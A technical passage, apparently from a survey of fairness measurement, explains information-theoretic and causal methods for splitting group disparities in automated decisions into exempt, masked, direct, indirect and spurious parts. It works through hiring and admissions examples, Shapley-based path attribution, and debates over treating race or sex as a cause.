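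Masking can also be partial. Suppose a hiring score is Ŷ = Z + U₁ + U₂, where all three terms are independent fair bits. A score of 0 or 3 reveals the group, and a score of 1 or 2 leaves odds of two to one. The visible disparity is

1 − ¾ × h(1/3) ≈ 0.311 bits

where h(1/3) ≈ 0.918 is the entropy of a coin that lands heads a third of the time. The total is one bit, because anyone who knew U₁ and U₂ could subtract them, so the masked part is about 0.689 bits.

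The word "masked" can mislead, however, because a large masked share doesn't mean that the disparity is concealed. Take the lender that approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and assume that belonging to group B never helps anyone. Then 20% of applicants would get a different decision in the other group, and the total disparity is 0.2 bits. Only 0.029 bits are visible, so the remaining 86% counts as masked, even though the 20-point gap is easy to see. This happens because the total disparity grows in proportion to the gap, while mutual information, which measures the visible part, does not. Masked disparity is worrying when the two groups' approval rates are equal.

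### Six properties

Let X_c be the critical features and X_g the others. Dutta and colleagues require six things of any measure M of non-exempt disparity:

1. **Zero influence.** M is zero if the group has no causal influence on the decision.
2. **Visible disparity.** M is positive if the decision has unique information about the group that the critical features lack, that is, if Uni(Z:Ŷ|X_c) > 0.
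3. **Masked disparity.** M is positive in the advertisement example, as long as the group itself is not a critical feature. But M is zero if one can divide the unobserved factors into two sets, U_a and U_b, so that (Z,U_a) and (Ŷ,U_b) are independent given X_c.
4. **No exemptions.** If no feature is critical, M equals the total disparity.
5. **More exemptions.** Moving a feature from X_g to X_c never increases M.
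6. **Complete exemption.** If every feature is critical, M is zero.

The condition in the third property describes a model that uses the critical features as given. U_a contains the factors that can affect the decision only through the critical features, and U_b contains the factors that enter the model from elsewhere.

### Where the obvious measures fail

Three measures seem natural for the disparity that the critical features do not account for. Conditional mutual information, I(Z;Ŷ|X_c), compares people with the same critical features, as the university calculation does. Unique information, Uni(Z:Ŷ|X_c), is the part of the visible disparity that the critical features do not share. A path-based measure is the average change in the decision when the group is changed only along causal routes that avoid the critical features.

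Dutta and colleagues test them on six hiring examples. Z and the unobserved factors are again fair bits, and Z ⊕ U₁ equals 1 when exactly one of Z and U₁ is 1. The path-based figures are average changes in Ŷ, and the others are in bits.

| Example | X_c | X_g | Ŷ | M should be | I(Z;Ŷ∣X_c) | Uni(Z:Ŷ∣X_c) | Path-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coding test | Z + U₁ | U₂ | Z + U₁ + U₂ | zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
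| Biased aptitude test | U₁ | Z + U₂ | Z + U₁ + U₂ | positive | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.5 |
| Code samples | Z + U₁ | U₁ | U₁ | zero | **0.5** | 0 | 0 |
| Advertisement, skill critical | U₁ | Z | Z ⊕ U₁ | positive | 1 | **0** | 0.5 |
| Advertisement, nothing critical | none | Z, U₁ | Z ⊕ U₁ | positive | **0** | **0** | 0.5 |
| Subtracted scores | Z + U₁ | U₁ | Z | positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0** |

Bold figures are wrong answers. Each measure has at least one.

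Conditional mutual information wrongly indicates discrimination in the code samples example. The coding test gives group B an extra point, but the employer works out each applicant's real ability from samples of their code and hires on that alone, so group doesn't affect the outcome. With 100 applicants in each group, it hires 50 from each. But conditional mutual information compares people with the same test score. Among applicants who score 1, the employer hires all 50 from group A, who are able, and none of the 50 from group B, who are less able, which looks like discrimination against group B.

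Unique information avoids this error because it can never exceed I(Z;Ŷ). It is therefore zero for both versions of the advertisement, where the rates are equal.

The path-based measure detects both advertisements but misses the disparity when the employer subtracts one score from the other. The only causal route from the group to that decision runs through the coding test, which is critical. But the coding score alone carries only half a bit about the group, as with the two course scores that revealed the group when subtracted, so it cannot account for the full bit in the decision. The path-based measure can also flag a fair decision. If the employer subtracts Z from the biased coding score and hires on the result, the group's two influences cancel and the decision is fair, but the measure still flags it because a change along one route alone would alter the decision.

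### The proposed measure and the four-part split

Dutta and colleagues propose

M* = min Uni((Z,U_a):(Ŷ,U_b)|X_c)

where the minimum runs over all ways of dividing the unobserved factors U into U_a and U_b. It gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0.5 bits for the six examples, in the order of the table.

Taking the minimum avoids attributing to the model noise that was already in a critical feature. In the biased coding test example, someone who knew U₁ and U₂ could recover the group from the score exactly. But U₁ entered through the coding test, and the model did nothing to remove it. Putting U₁ in U_a and U₂ in U_b makes (Z,U₁) and (Ŷ,U₂) independent given the test score, so M* is zero. In the biased aptitude test example, the four possible divisions give 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5 bits, so the minimum is 1 bit.

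Short arguments show that M* has all six properties:

- Putting every factor in U_b gives a value no greater than the total disparity. So M* cannot exceed the total, and it is zero when the total is zero (property 1).
- Discarding U_a and U_b cannot increase unique information, so M* is at least Uni(Z:Ŷ|X_c) (property 2).
- Unique information is part of conditional mutual information, so it vanishes under the independence condition. In both advertisements, M* works out at one bit (property 3).
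- With no critical features, each division gives H(Ŷ|U_b). This is smallest when U_b contains everything, and it then equals the total disparity (property 4).
- Adding a feature to X_c cannot increase unique information for any division, so it cannot increase the minimum (property 5).
- If all features are critical, they determine Ŷ. Putting every factor in U_a then gives zero (property 6).

Combining exempt and non-exempt with visible and masked splits the total disparity into four parts, and Dutta and colleagues prove that none of them can be negative:

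| | Visible | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exempt | Uni(Z:Ŷ∣X_c) | M* − Uni(Z:Ŷ∣X_c) |
| Exempt | Red(Z:(Ŷ,X_c)) | whatever remains of the total |

In both examples that use the score Z + U₁ + U₂, the total disparity of 1 bit splits into 0.311 visible and 0.689 masked. Both amounts are exempt if the group's extra point comes from the coding test, and neither is exempt if it comes from the aptitude test. The distribution of scores in each group is the same in both cases.

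The lender that approved 80% of group A's high earners and only 50% of group B's is a less artificial example of what M* adds. With income as the critical feature, the unique-information measure counts the whole disparity as exempt. Suppose that approval also depends on a second score, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and independent of income and group, and that the lender sets a lower cutoff on this score for high earners in group A than for those in group B. M* is then about 0.10 bits. All of it comes from high earners whose second score would be good enough in group A but not in group B, and an auditor would want to find this disparity.

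Whether M* is zero or positive is more trustworthy than its exact value, because the six properties do not determine a unique measure. For example, doubling M* and capping the result at the total disparity gives another measure with all six properties. In the subtracted scores example, the whole bit is non-exempt under this new measure, but only half of it is under M*. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their properties do not fix the scale and that they have no practical interpretation for a given number of bits.

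The longer paper also revises one property from the earlier conference paper, *An Information-Theoretic Quantification of Discrimination with Exempt Features* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020), which had four properties and a different measure. The conference paper excused any decision that is independent of the group given the critical features, including the advertisement example, which has no critical features. It did so because U₁ might be a coin toss, and combining someone's race with a coin toss hides their race and could even guard against discrimination. But if U₁ is coding skill or income, the same equation describes an employer or landlord who shuts out the qualified members of one group. The longer paper counts both cases as non-exempt and leaves open how to let a user choose which factors may mask the group. With either measure, someone must first decide what U₁ represents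 for the result to be sensible.

### Why observed data cannot settle the question

M* requires the true causal model, which auditors rarely have. Dutta and colleagues prove that any measure with all six properties must depend on more than the joint distribution of Z, X_c, X_g and Ŷ. The proof uses two cases in which Z and U are independent fair bits.

- **The employer corrects a faulty test.** The test software flips the results of group B, so X_c = Z ⊕ U. The employer also records the group, X_g = Z, and uses Ŷ = X_c ⊕ X_g, which equals U. It hires on ability, the group has no influence, and property 1 requires M = 0.
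- **The employer corrupts a sound test.** The test measures ability correctly, so X_c = U. Again X_g = Z and Ŷ = X_c ⊕ X_g, which now equals Z ⊕ U. This is the advertisement example, and property 3 requires M > 0.

In both cases, Z and X_c are independent fair bits, and they fix the other two variables in the same way. The records therefore contain the same four combinations, each for a quarter of applicants:

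| Z | X_c | X_g | Ŷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A measure that uses only this distribution must give the same value in both cases, so it cannot be zero in one and positive in the other. ∎

The employer's rule, Ŷ = X_c ⊕ X_g, is also the same in both cases, so running the model on altered inputs would not tell them apart either. An auditor would have to find out what the test measures, perhaps by having someone mark group B's code by hand.

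The difficulty arises even without a test that reverses one group's results, which would be far-fetched. Suppose an employer hires everyone who passes one test, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B pass. If everyone who would pass as a member of group B would also pass as a member of group A, the total disparity is 0.2 bits. If each person would pass in exactly one of the two groups, it is 1 bit. The employer's records are consistent with both values and with any value in between. Property 4 requires M to equal the total disparity when no feature is critical, so M cannot satisfy even this property without an assumption about individuals. It is often reasonable to assume that belonging to group B never helps anyone, but the data cannot establish this.

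### Substitutes that use only observed data

Dutta and colleagues suggest three measures for auditors who have no causal model. The third conditions on the critical features and on other features, X′, that the auditor suspects mask the group.

| Property | Uni(Z:Ŷ∣X_c) | I(Z;Ŷ∣X_c) | I(Z;Ŷ∣X_c,X′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Zero if the group has no influence | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| 2. Detects unique information | Yes | Yes | Not always |
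| 3. Detects masked disparity | No | If the mask comes from X_c | If the mask comes from X_c and X′ |
| 4. Equals the total if nothing is critical | No | No | No |
| 5. Never rises with more exemptions | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Zero if everything is critical | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Unique information is the cautious choice because it never exceeds M*, so a positive value means that some non-exempt disparity exists. A value of zero doesn't show whether any exists. Dutta and Hamman present unique information as the working measure and reserve M* for the harder cases. They also weaken the fourth property to suit it, so that when there are no critical features, the measure has to equal only the visible disparity.

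How well the third measure works depends on the choice of X′. In the advertisement example with no critical features, choosing coding skill as X′ gives the full bit. In the biased aptitude test example, choosing the aptitude score as X′ gives zero, because the two scores together determine the decision. "Justifiable fairness", an existing criterion, avoids this choice by requiring I(Z;Ŷ|X_s) = 0 for every set of features X_s that includes the critical ones. It detects the disparity in the advertisement example when group and skill are separate columns, but not when a single code contains both, as two digits of a postcode might. It also gives the same false alarm in the code samples example.

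Dutta and colleagues tested the measures on simulated job advertisements. They had written the causal models themselves, so they could calculate M* directly. In one simulation, a newspaper looking for an editor shows its advertisement mainly to people with good writing scores whose politics match its own. To appear neutral, it also shows the advertisement to people with low writing scores whose politics don't match. A neural network learned this rule with about 99% accuracy, and nearly all of the disparity in its decisions was masked and non-exempt. Unique information did not detect this disparity, but conditional mutual information did, with the writing score as the critical feature. In another simulation, the past decisions contained no bias, but conditional mutual information falsely indicated that they did.

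Dutta and colleagues trained a network on the Adult census records to reduce I(Z;Ŷ), where Z is sex, with weekly working hours as the critical feature X_c. After training, I(Z;Ŷ|X_c) was larger than I(Z;Ŷ). The excess could be masked disparity, or it could be the same kind of false alarm as in the code samples example. Telling which would require a causal model of how the features arise, and real data doesn't come with one.

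### Who decides which features are critical

All of these methods take the list of critical features as given. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of features to the law or to experts in the field, as does a later chapter by Kamiran and Žliobaitė, *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (2013). Dutta and colleagues want computer scientists to choose them together with lawyers and social scientists. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) translates principles of UK discrimination law into decision theory.

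The choice of which features to treat as job-related can determine how much of the disparity is explained. Žliobaitė and colleagues tried each feature of the Adult data in turn as the explanation for the income gap between men and women. Race explained none of the gap, while "relationship" explained a large part because it nearly identifies a person's sex. They doubt that "relationship" is an acceptable justification but leave that decision to lawyers. Computer scientists who choose the features themselves can make odd choices. In a test on German credit records, Dutta and colleagues used the number of existing credits at the bank as the only critical feature, though few lenders would claim it as their only business necessity.

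An employer can game M, as it could game conditional demographic parity, by asking for a long list of features to be treated as critical. The biased aptitude test produces one bit of non-exempt disparity when only the coding test is critical and none when both tests are, even though the decisions are the same. An auditor can at least make this visible by reporting M, or its substitute, for several lists, starting with the features that nobody disputes.

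The exemption also covers any use of a critical feature, however excessive. Suppose 90% of men and 70% of women can lift the weight that a firefighter's job requires, but a fire department demands a much heavier weight that only 50% of men and 10% of women can lift. The gap doubles from 20 points to 40. If lifting strength is the critical feature, the non-exempt disparity is zero with either weight, because the decision depends only on strength. A better choice is to treat as critical only whether a person can lift the weight the job requires. The heavier standard then leaves at least 0.10 bits of non-exempt disparity.

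### When a critical feature is itself biased

In the biased coding test example, a member of group B scores one point more than an equally able member of group A, and the resulting disparity is fully exempt under the measure. The extra point might reflect real skill that group B gained from better schooling, or it might come from test questions that favour group B for reasons unrelated to the work. The equation X_c = Z + U₁ describes both cases. But if the point comes from the questions, the test does not measure what the job requires, and the argument for exempting it fails.

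Programme choice could also result from discrimination, just as occupation could in the wage example. Žliobaitė and colleagues rule this out by assuming that any bad discrimination in the historical records works directly through sex, not through another feature. Merit ratings raise the same problem in pay cases, since a manager who underrates women gives them lower ratings, which can then be used to justify lower pay.

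Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh argue in *From Explaining to Diagnosing* that the right response to an explanation depends on whether the bias comes from the decision system or reflects inequality in society. A gap in test scores calls for a new test if the questions are biased, but for training or wider recruitment if the gap comes from unequal schooling. Splitting disparity into exempt and non-exempt parts does not distinguish between these two sources.

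The auditor can sometimes replace the suspect feature with a better measure of the same thing. If reviewers recover U₁ by assessing code samples without knowing the applicant's group, the auditor can treat that assessment as critical instead of the coding test. Every applicant's score is still Z + U₁ + U₂, but M* rises from zero to one bit, and the whole disparity changes from exempt to non-exempt. An auditor should therefore check what a critical feature measures in each group before using it to exempt any disparity.

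## Tracing disparity along causal paths

Scores and decisions alone cannot show whether a gap in test scores comes from biased questions or unequal schooling. Researchers who take the causal position hold that a disparity remains unexplained until someone shows how group membership affects the decision. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on fairness in psychological testing, argues that measures such as equalized odds are valuable for detecting disparities, but that tracing the pathways behind them requires causal reasoning.

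Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, imagine a company that hires everyone with higher education and nobody else. Education makes people in this society less religious, so every educated applicant is a non-believer and every other applicant is a believer. The company therefore hires all the non-believers and none of the believers. If religion instead affected education, because universities turned believers away, the records and the company's rule would be the same, so interventional and distributional attribution would each give the same answer in both societies. But being a believer causes people to be rejected only in the second society, where it keeps them from getting a degree. In the first, a believer who lost their faith would still have no degree, and the company would still reject them.

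### Structural causal models

One can draw a structural causal model, the set of equations introduced in the previous section, as a graph. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation. Zhang and Bareinboim use this graph, which they call the standard fairness model:

```
        C
     ↙  ↓  ↘
  Z ──→ W ──→ Ŷ
  └───────────↑
```

The features X now divide into mediators W and confounders C. Mediators are features that the group may influence, such as education. Confounders are related to both the group and the decision, but the group does not influence them. In *Causal Fairness Analysis of ADHD Status and High School STEM Outcomes* (2026), for example, family income and status may affect both who gets an ADHD diagnosis and how well students do in science, so students with and without a diagnosis could have different results even if the diagnosis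 had no effect.

The graph contains three kinds of route from group to decision:

- **Direct:** Z → Ŷ
- **Indirect:** Z → W → Ŷ
- **Spurious:** Z ← C → Ŷ, or Z ← C → W → Ŷ

Spurious routes start by going backwards along an arrow into Z, so they carry correlation and not an effect of the group.

An intervention replaces the equation for Z with a fixed value and does not change the other equations or each person's unobserved factors U. Ŷ(0) is the decision a person would get as a member of group A, and W(0) is the education they would have.

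*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives two models of a simplified Berkeley admissions case. In the first, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments, which admit 80% of applicants, while the other departments admit 10%. In the second, departments make no difference, and the university admits 24% of men and 10% of women. Both models produce a gap of 14 points, but the gap is entirely indirect in the first and entirely direct in the second. Admission rates by department would distinguish these models, but not the two societies in the religion example, which differ only in the direction of an arrow.

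### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the demographic parity gap always splits into three effects, one for each kind of route. The proof starts with group B (Z = 1) and changes one thing at a time until the approval rate equals group A's. Let Ŷ(0, W(1)) be the decision on someone whom the employer treats as a member of group A, but who has the education they would have in group B. Then

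Direct = P(Ŷ(0, W(1)) = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1)

Indirect = P(Ŷ(0, W(0)) = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Ŷ(0, W(1)) = 1 | Z = 1)

Spurious = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) − P(Ŷ(0, W(0)) = 1 | Z = 1)

Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1), which is the gap. Zhang and Bareinboim's version, the "causal explanation formula", contains minus signs because it defines some of the effects for the opposite change of group.

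Nobody can observe Ŷ(0, W(1)). But if the graph is right and the unobserved factors behind different variables are independent, the effects reduce to quantities in ordinary records. With ŷ for Ŷ = 1, and sums over all values of w and c:

Direct = Σ [P(ŷ | Z=0, w, c) − P(ŷ | Z=1, w, c)] P(w | Z=1, c) P(c | Z=1)

Indirect = Σ P(ŷ | Z=0, w, c) [P(w | Z=0, c) − P(w | Z=1, c)] P(c | Z=1)

Spurious = Σ P(ŷ | Z=0, w, c) P(w | Z=0, c) [P(c | Z=0) − P(c | Z=1)]

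Suppose an employer has these records, where C is the region of birth and W is a degree:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Born in the city | 75% | 25% |
| Has a degree, if born in the city | 80% | 60% |
| Has a degree, if born in the country | 40% | 20% |
| Hired, with a degree | 80% | 60% |
| Hired, without a degree | 20% | 20% |
| Hired overall | 62% | 32% |

The gap is 30 points. In group B, 30% have a degree. If the employer hired them at group A's rates, 80% with a degree and 20% without, it would hire 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% of them, so the direct effect is 6 points. If they also earned degrees at group A's rates for their own regions, half would have one, and the employer would hire 50%. The indirect effect is therefore 12 points. The remaining 12 points, from 50% to 62%, come from where people were born, so they are spurious.

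The answer depends on the starting group and on the order of the changes:

| Starting group and first change | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, treatment first | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Group B, degrees first | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Group A, treatment first | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Group A, degrees first | 10 | 12 | 8 |

Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two orders for one group, which gives 8 direct and 10 indirect points for group B. This average is the Shapley value with the two routes as the players. In a linear model without interactions, all four rows would be the same.

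Kitagawa's method has the same ambiguity, for the same reason. Without confounders, the formulas for the direct and indirect effects are exactly her calculation, with the direct effect as the "unexplained" part. The causal interpretation comes from the graph, which the auditor has to defend separately.

### Estimates from simulated and real data

In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, approval depends on whether a weighted sum of group, confounder, mediator and noise passes a threshold. With the threshold at zero, the gap was 0.352, of which 0.231 was spurious, 0.075 direct and 0.046 indirect. (One line of the paper swaps the spurious and indirect figures, as its later calculations show.) In another simulation, with 5,000 samples, the gap was only 0.009, even though the direct and indirect effects were each about 0.8 in size, in opposite directions.

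Real data can show the same pattern on a smaller scale. In the patient records that *FairCauseSyn* (2025) analyses, the gap between men and women was about −1.2 points, well within its margin of error. The direct effect was about −4.8 points, to men's disadvantage, but the indirect effect offset nearly all of it. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes a study of deaths in intensive care, in which the gap between Indigenous and other patients in Australia had the opposite sign to the gap between Black and White patients in the United States. The causal decomposition still showed consistent mechanisms in both countries.

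Plečko and Bareinboim applied their method to US government employees in 2018 census data, where men earned $14,000 a year more than women. They treated age, race and nationality as confounders, and family status, education and work information as mediators. They report a direct effect of $9,980 (± $1,049), an indirect effect of $5,126 (± $778) and a spurious effect of −$1,675 (± $955). If the negative spurious effect narrowed the gap, the three effects add up to about $13,400, close to the observed gap. Under the paper's own formula, a negative spurious effect would widen the gap and bring the total to about $16,800, so the first reading is more likely.

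Like the economists' unexplained part, the direct effect also includes the influence of features missing from the data, such as years out of work. They therefore go too far in calling it evidence of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a protected attribute.

Group averages can also hide where a disparity arises. Blau and Fariha (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, search for the subpopulations where a gap is largest or reversed, and for the factors that cause it there. *Causal Variance Decompositions for Measuring Health Inequalities* (2025) handles more than two groups by squaring each group's deviation, so that gains in one cannot cancel losses in another.

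### Credit for paths and features

If a model does not take Z as an input, Z has no direct effect on its decisions, and the whole gap comes through the features. The single indirect effect is then too coarse, because it combines the contributions of all the features.

*Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (Pan, Cui and colleagues, 2021) divides the gap among individual paths. The method lists every path in the graph that can carry a dependence between group and prediction, including spurious paths, and treats these paths as the players in a Shapley division. To find the value of a set of paths, it sends each person's real group along the paths in the set and a randomly drawn group along all the others. It uses regressions to recompute each feature from its causes, keeping the person's own residual, and the model scores the result. The set's value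 is the difference between the groups' average scores.

Suppose a score is 2·income + 2·savings. Average income is one unit higher in group A, and savings are half of income plus an amount unrelated to the group. The gap of 3 has two paths:

- Z → income → Ŷ contributes 2.
- Z → income → savings → Ŷ contributes 1.

Feature attribution methods have to decide which feature gets credit for the second path. Asymmetric Shapley values, proposed by Frye, Rowat and Feige in 2020, count only the feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. Causal Shapley values, proposed by Heskes and colleagues the same year, keep all orderings but let an intervention on a feature change everything downstream of it.

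| Method | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley, ignoring the graph | 2 | 1 |
| Causal Shapley | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 3 | 0 |

A developer who wants to know what the model responds to would prefer the first row, and someone looking for the origin of the gap would prefer the last, but listing the paths provides both pieces of information.

The same thing happened when Pan and colleagues trained a model on data from a US health survey of 14,704 people to predict 15-year survival. They took the causal graph from earlier work. Economic status contributed 3.24 points to the gap between White and non-White people on its own and 0.31 points through the sedimentation rate, a blood test for inflammation. The asymmetric Shapley value for economic status was 3.55 points, the sum of the two.

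They also trained models on the Adult census records and on the records of 6,172 defendants from the COMPAS dataset. The largest contributions, in percentage points, were:

| Adult: path from sex to prediction | Points | COMPAS: path from race to prediction | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 11.6 | Age | 10.9 |
| Working hours | 2.4 | Prior crimes | 6.6 |
| Marital status → education | 1.1 | Juvenile record → prior crimes | 1.7 |
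| Marital status → working hours | 1.0 | Age → juvenile record → prior crimes | 0.5 |
| Relationship | −1.3 | Age → juvenile record | 0.5 |
| Marital status → relationship | −3.1 | Age → prior crimes | −1.7 |

Positive figures indicate an advantage for men in Adult and for White defendants in COMPAS. When the model was a neural network, the sum of the path contributions differed from the total gap by 7% on Adult and 6% on COMPAS. For path-specific effects, an older measure that evaluates each path separately, the difference was 23% on Adult and 59% on COMPAS.

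*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) finds that about 16 points of the 19-point gap between men and women in Adult are direct, which appears to differ from Pan and colleagues' result. Both results can be right, because the 2026 study decomposes people's incomes, whereas Pan and colleagues decompose the predictions of models that are not given sex as an input and must rely on features related to it.

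The causal graph assumed for Adult is more questionable than the arithmetic. It has an arrow from sex to marital status, but in the 1990s every marriage in the United States was between a man and a woman, so sex could hardly have affected how likely people were to be married. The dataset covers only people who worked, and married women were less likely to work. The association between sex and marital status is therefore probably due in large part to who was included in the data, and the path through marital status may not be an effect of sex at all.

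Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, avoid this problem by generating the data themselves. They built 60,800 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics and had four language models and four vision-language models score them. They then split the effect of a protected attribute into a path through education and experience, which an employer might justify, and a path through name and address, which it could not. They found five patterns of discrimination that overall measures miss. The causal graph is correct for these résumés because the résumés were generated from it, but it holds for real applicants only as far as its assumptions do, such as the assumption that first names depend only on sex and age.

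### Disparity that a cutoff adds

Most models produce a score, and a cutoff turns it into a decision. *Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) shows that this step can create disparity. If past employers hired 49% of women and 51% of men, and nothing else is known about the applicants, the best score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. A cutoff of 0.5 then rejects all the women and accepts all the men, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

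The margin complement is the difference between the decision and the score, and it can be decomposed by path in the same way as the score. Under the standard fairness model, the best possible score provably has the same direct, indirect and spurious effects as the true outcome Y. An auditor can therefore say, for each kind of path, how much of the disparity in decisions comes from past outcomes and how much the cutoff adds or removes.

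A cutoff can also move disparity between routes without changing the total. Suppose 70% of men and 50% of women have a doctorate. Past employers hired 60% of women with a doctorate and 10% of women without one, and both rates were 10 points higher for men. The overall gap in hiring rates was 20 points, half direct and half indirect. Applying a cutoff of 0.5 to these rates hires exactly the people with doctorates. The gap is still 20 points, but all of it is now indirect, so a defence based on the doctorate would cover all of it.

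### What the graph has to get right

Researchers disagree on where even common features belong in the causal graph. Plečko and Bareinboim list postcode among the confounders, so disparity through it is spurious, whereas Yu and colleagues treat address as a mediator, which makes the same disparity an indirect effect of race. Age in the COMPAS data is also hard to classify. Race does not change anyone's age, so Pan and colleagues leave the edge between race and age undirected, and the largest path in their table would be spurious under the standard fairness model.

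An algorithm can suggest a causal graph by testing which variables are independent of each other, but different graphs can imply the same independences. For COMPAS, Pan and colleagues ran such an algorithm and then corrected some arrows by hand. If the direction of an arrow between two features remains unknown and this would make paths contradict each other, their method merges the features and gives them joint credit.

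The formulas also assume that the records contain every important confounder. If the employer in the worked example had not recorded region of birth, the same calculation would give 6 direct points, 24 indirect and none spurious. The estimated indirect effect would double, and the employer could not detect the mistake from the remaining data.

Unlike an economist studying wages, an auditor who can run the model knows the arrows from the features to the decision exactly, so only the arrows between group and features remain in doubt. Even with a correct graph, exempting the path through a critical feature can excuse a disparity that the feature does not account for, as happened with the subtracted scores in the previous section. Plečko and Bareinboim also prove that when a group affects the outcome through mediators, records and a complete graph are not enough to calculate the effect on a particular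 individual.

### Sensitivity analysis and bounds

The causal part of the gap in the worked example depends on the share of group B that the employer would hire if they had belonged to group A. The example puts this share at 50%, but nobody can observe it. Sensitivity analysis shows how the result would change if the 50% figure were wrong. If an unrecorded confounder could shift it by up to 5 points, the direct and indirect effects together would lie between 13 and 23 points, and the spurious effect between 7 and 17. The figure would have to be wrong by 18 points for group membership to have no overall effect.

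Without any limit on hidden confounding, the 50% could be anything from zero to 100%, and the causal part anything from −32 to 68 points. Bounds are therefore useful only if the auditor can defend some assumptions. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives an algorithm to bound direct, indirect and spurious effects that the data do not determine.

We can also bound the share of individuals who are harmed. The employer hires 32% of group B and would hire 50% of the same people if they were members of group A. These two rates alone imply that between 18% and 50% of group B are people whom the employer rejects but would have hired as members of group A. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) bounds the share of people harmed in this sense separately for direct and indirect paths.

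### Whether race or sex can be a cause

All these effects depend on a supposition such as "if this applicant had belonged to group A". Paul Holland argued in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986) that something can be a cause only if an experimenter could in principle assign it to a person. Race and sex are attributes, not treatments, so on this view "the effect of race on hiring" has no clear meaning.

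Judea Pearl, who developed structural causal models, replies that an intervention in a model needs only the equations, not a practical way to carry it out. The moon, for example, causes the tides even though nobody can move it. His reply addresses the complaint that the intervention is impossible, but not that it is vague. An applicant "of another race" might have a different appearance, different parents or a different childhood, and the effect would differ in each case.

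Greiner and Rubin, in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011), replace race with the decision maker's perception of race, which an experimenter can change by changing the name on a résumé. Sen and Wasow, in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), similarly divide race into components, some of which an experimenter can change. These replies work well for the direct effect but much less well for the indirect effect, because changing the name on a résumé does not change the school the applicant attended.

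Hu and Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), arguing that many features a causal graph shows as effects of sex are part of what makes sex a social category. If being steered towards certain departments is part of what it is to be a woman in a given society, then department choice is not a separate variable that sex affects. Even better data could not then separate direct from indirect effects.

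A more modest interpretation avoids most of the dispute. In 2014, VanderWeele and Robinson suggested asking how much of a racial disparity would remain if a feature had the same distribution in both groups. In the worked example, if group B had group A's degree rate in each region and the employer still treated group B as it does now, group B's hiring rate would rise from 32% to 40% and the gap would shrink from 30 points to 22. This requires assumptions about the effect of a degree, but it does not require imagining an applicant of another race. It suits an auditor who is choosing a remedy, since remedies usually act on features. However, it does not explain how the groups came to have different degree rates, which was part of the causal position's original aim.

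## How to divide credit among correlated and interacting features

Few auditors have a causal graph they could defend. Most have to choose between running the model on altered inputs and working from records of its decisions. The two approaches can disagree sharply when features are correlated or when the effect of one feature depends on another. Dutta and colleagues compare them on three thought experiments small enough to solve by hand.

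### Three thought experiments

In each case, a college uses two features, X₁ and X₂, to make a decision Ŷ. An applicant's group Z and ability U are independent fair bits.

- **Twins:** X₁ = X₂ = Z + U, and Ŷ = X₁. Two course scores always agree, and the college uses only the first.
- **Amplification:** X₁ = Z + U, X₂ = U, and Ŷ = X₁ − X₂ = Z, as with the two course scores in the section on interventional credit.
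- **Masking:** X₁ = Z, X₂ = U, and Ŷ = Z ⊕ U, as at the college that admits one group's high scorers and the other's low scorers.

With two features, the Shapley formula reduces to

credit for X₁ = ½ v(X₁) + ½ [v(both) − v(X₂)]

For interventional credit, v is the disparity with constants in place of the absent features; for the potential contribution, it is the redundant information. All figures are in bits:

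| Case | Method | v(X₁) | v(X₂) | v(both) | Credit for X₁ | Credit for X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twins | Interventional | ½ | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Twins | Potential | ½ | ½ | ½ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Amplification | Interventional | ½ | 0 | 1 | ¾ | ¼ |
| Amplification | Potential | ½ | 0 | 1 | ¾ | ¼ |
| Masking | Interventional | 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| Masking | Potential | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Z + U has a value of ½ because a score of 0 or 2 identifies the group, while a score of 1, which half of applicants have, gives no information about it. Under masking, the credit for X₂ is ½ × 0 + ½ × (0 − 1) = −½.

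In the twins case, interventional credit correctly identifies the score the college uses. But a college that used only the second score would admit the same people, and so would one that averaged the two. The interventional credits for these three colleges are (½, 0), (0, ½) and (¼, ¼). The potential contributions are (¼, ¼) for all three, because their records are identical.

In the masking case, only interventional credit reveals the problem. The potential contribution divides I(Z;Ŷ), which is zero, so there is no credit to assign. An auditor with only the records could still find the problem by comparing applicants with the same score, since I(Z;Ŷ|X₂) is one bit.

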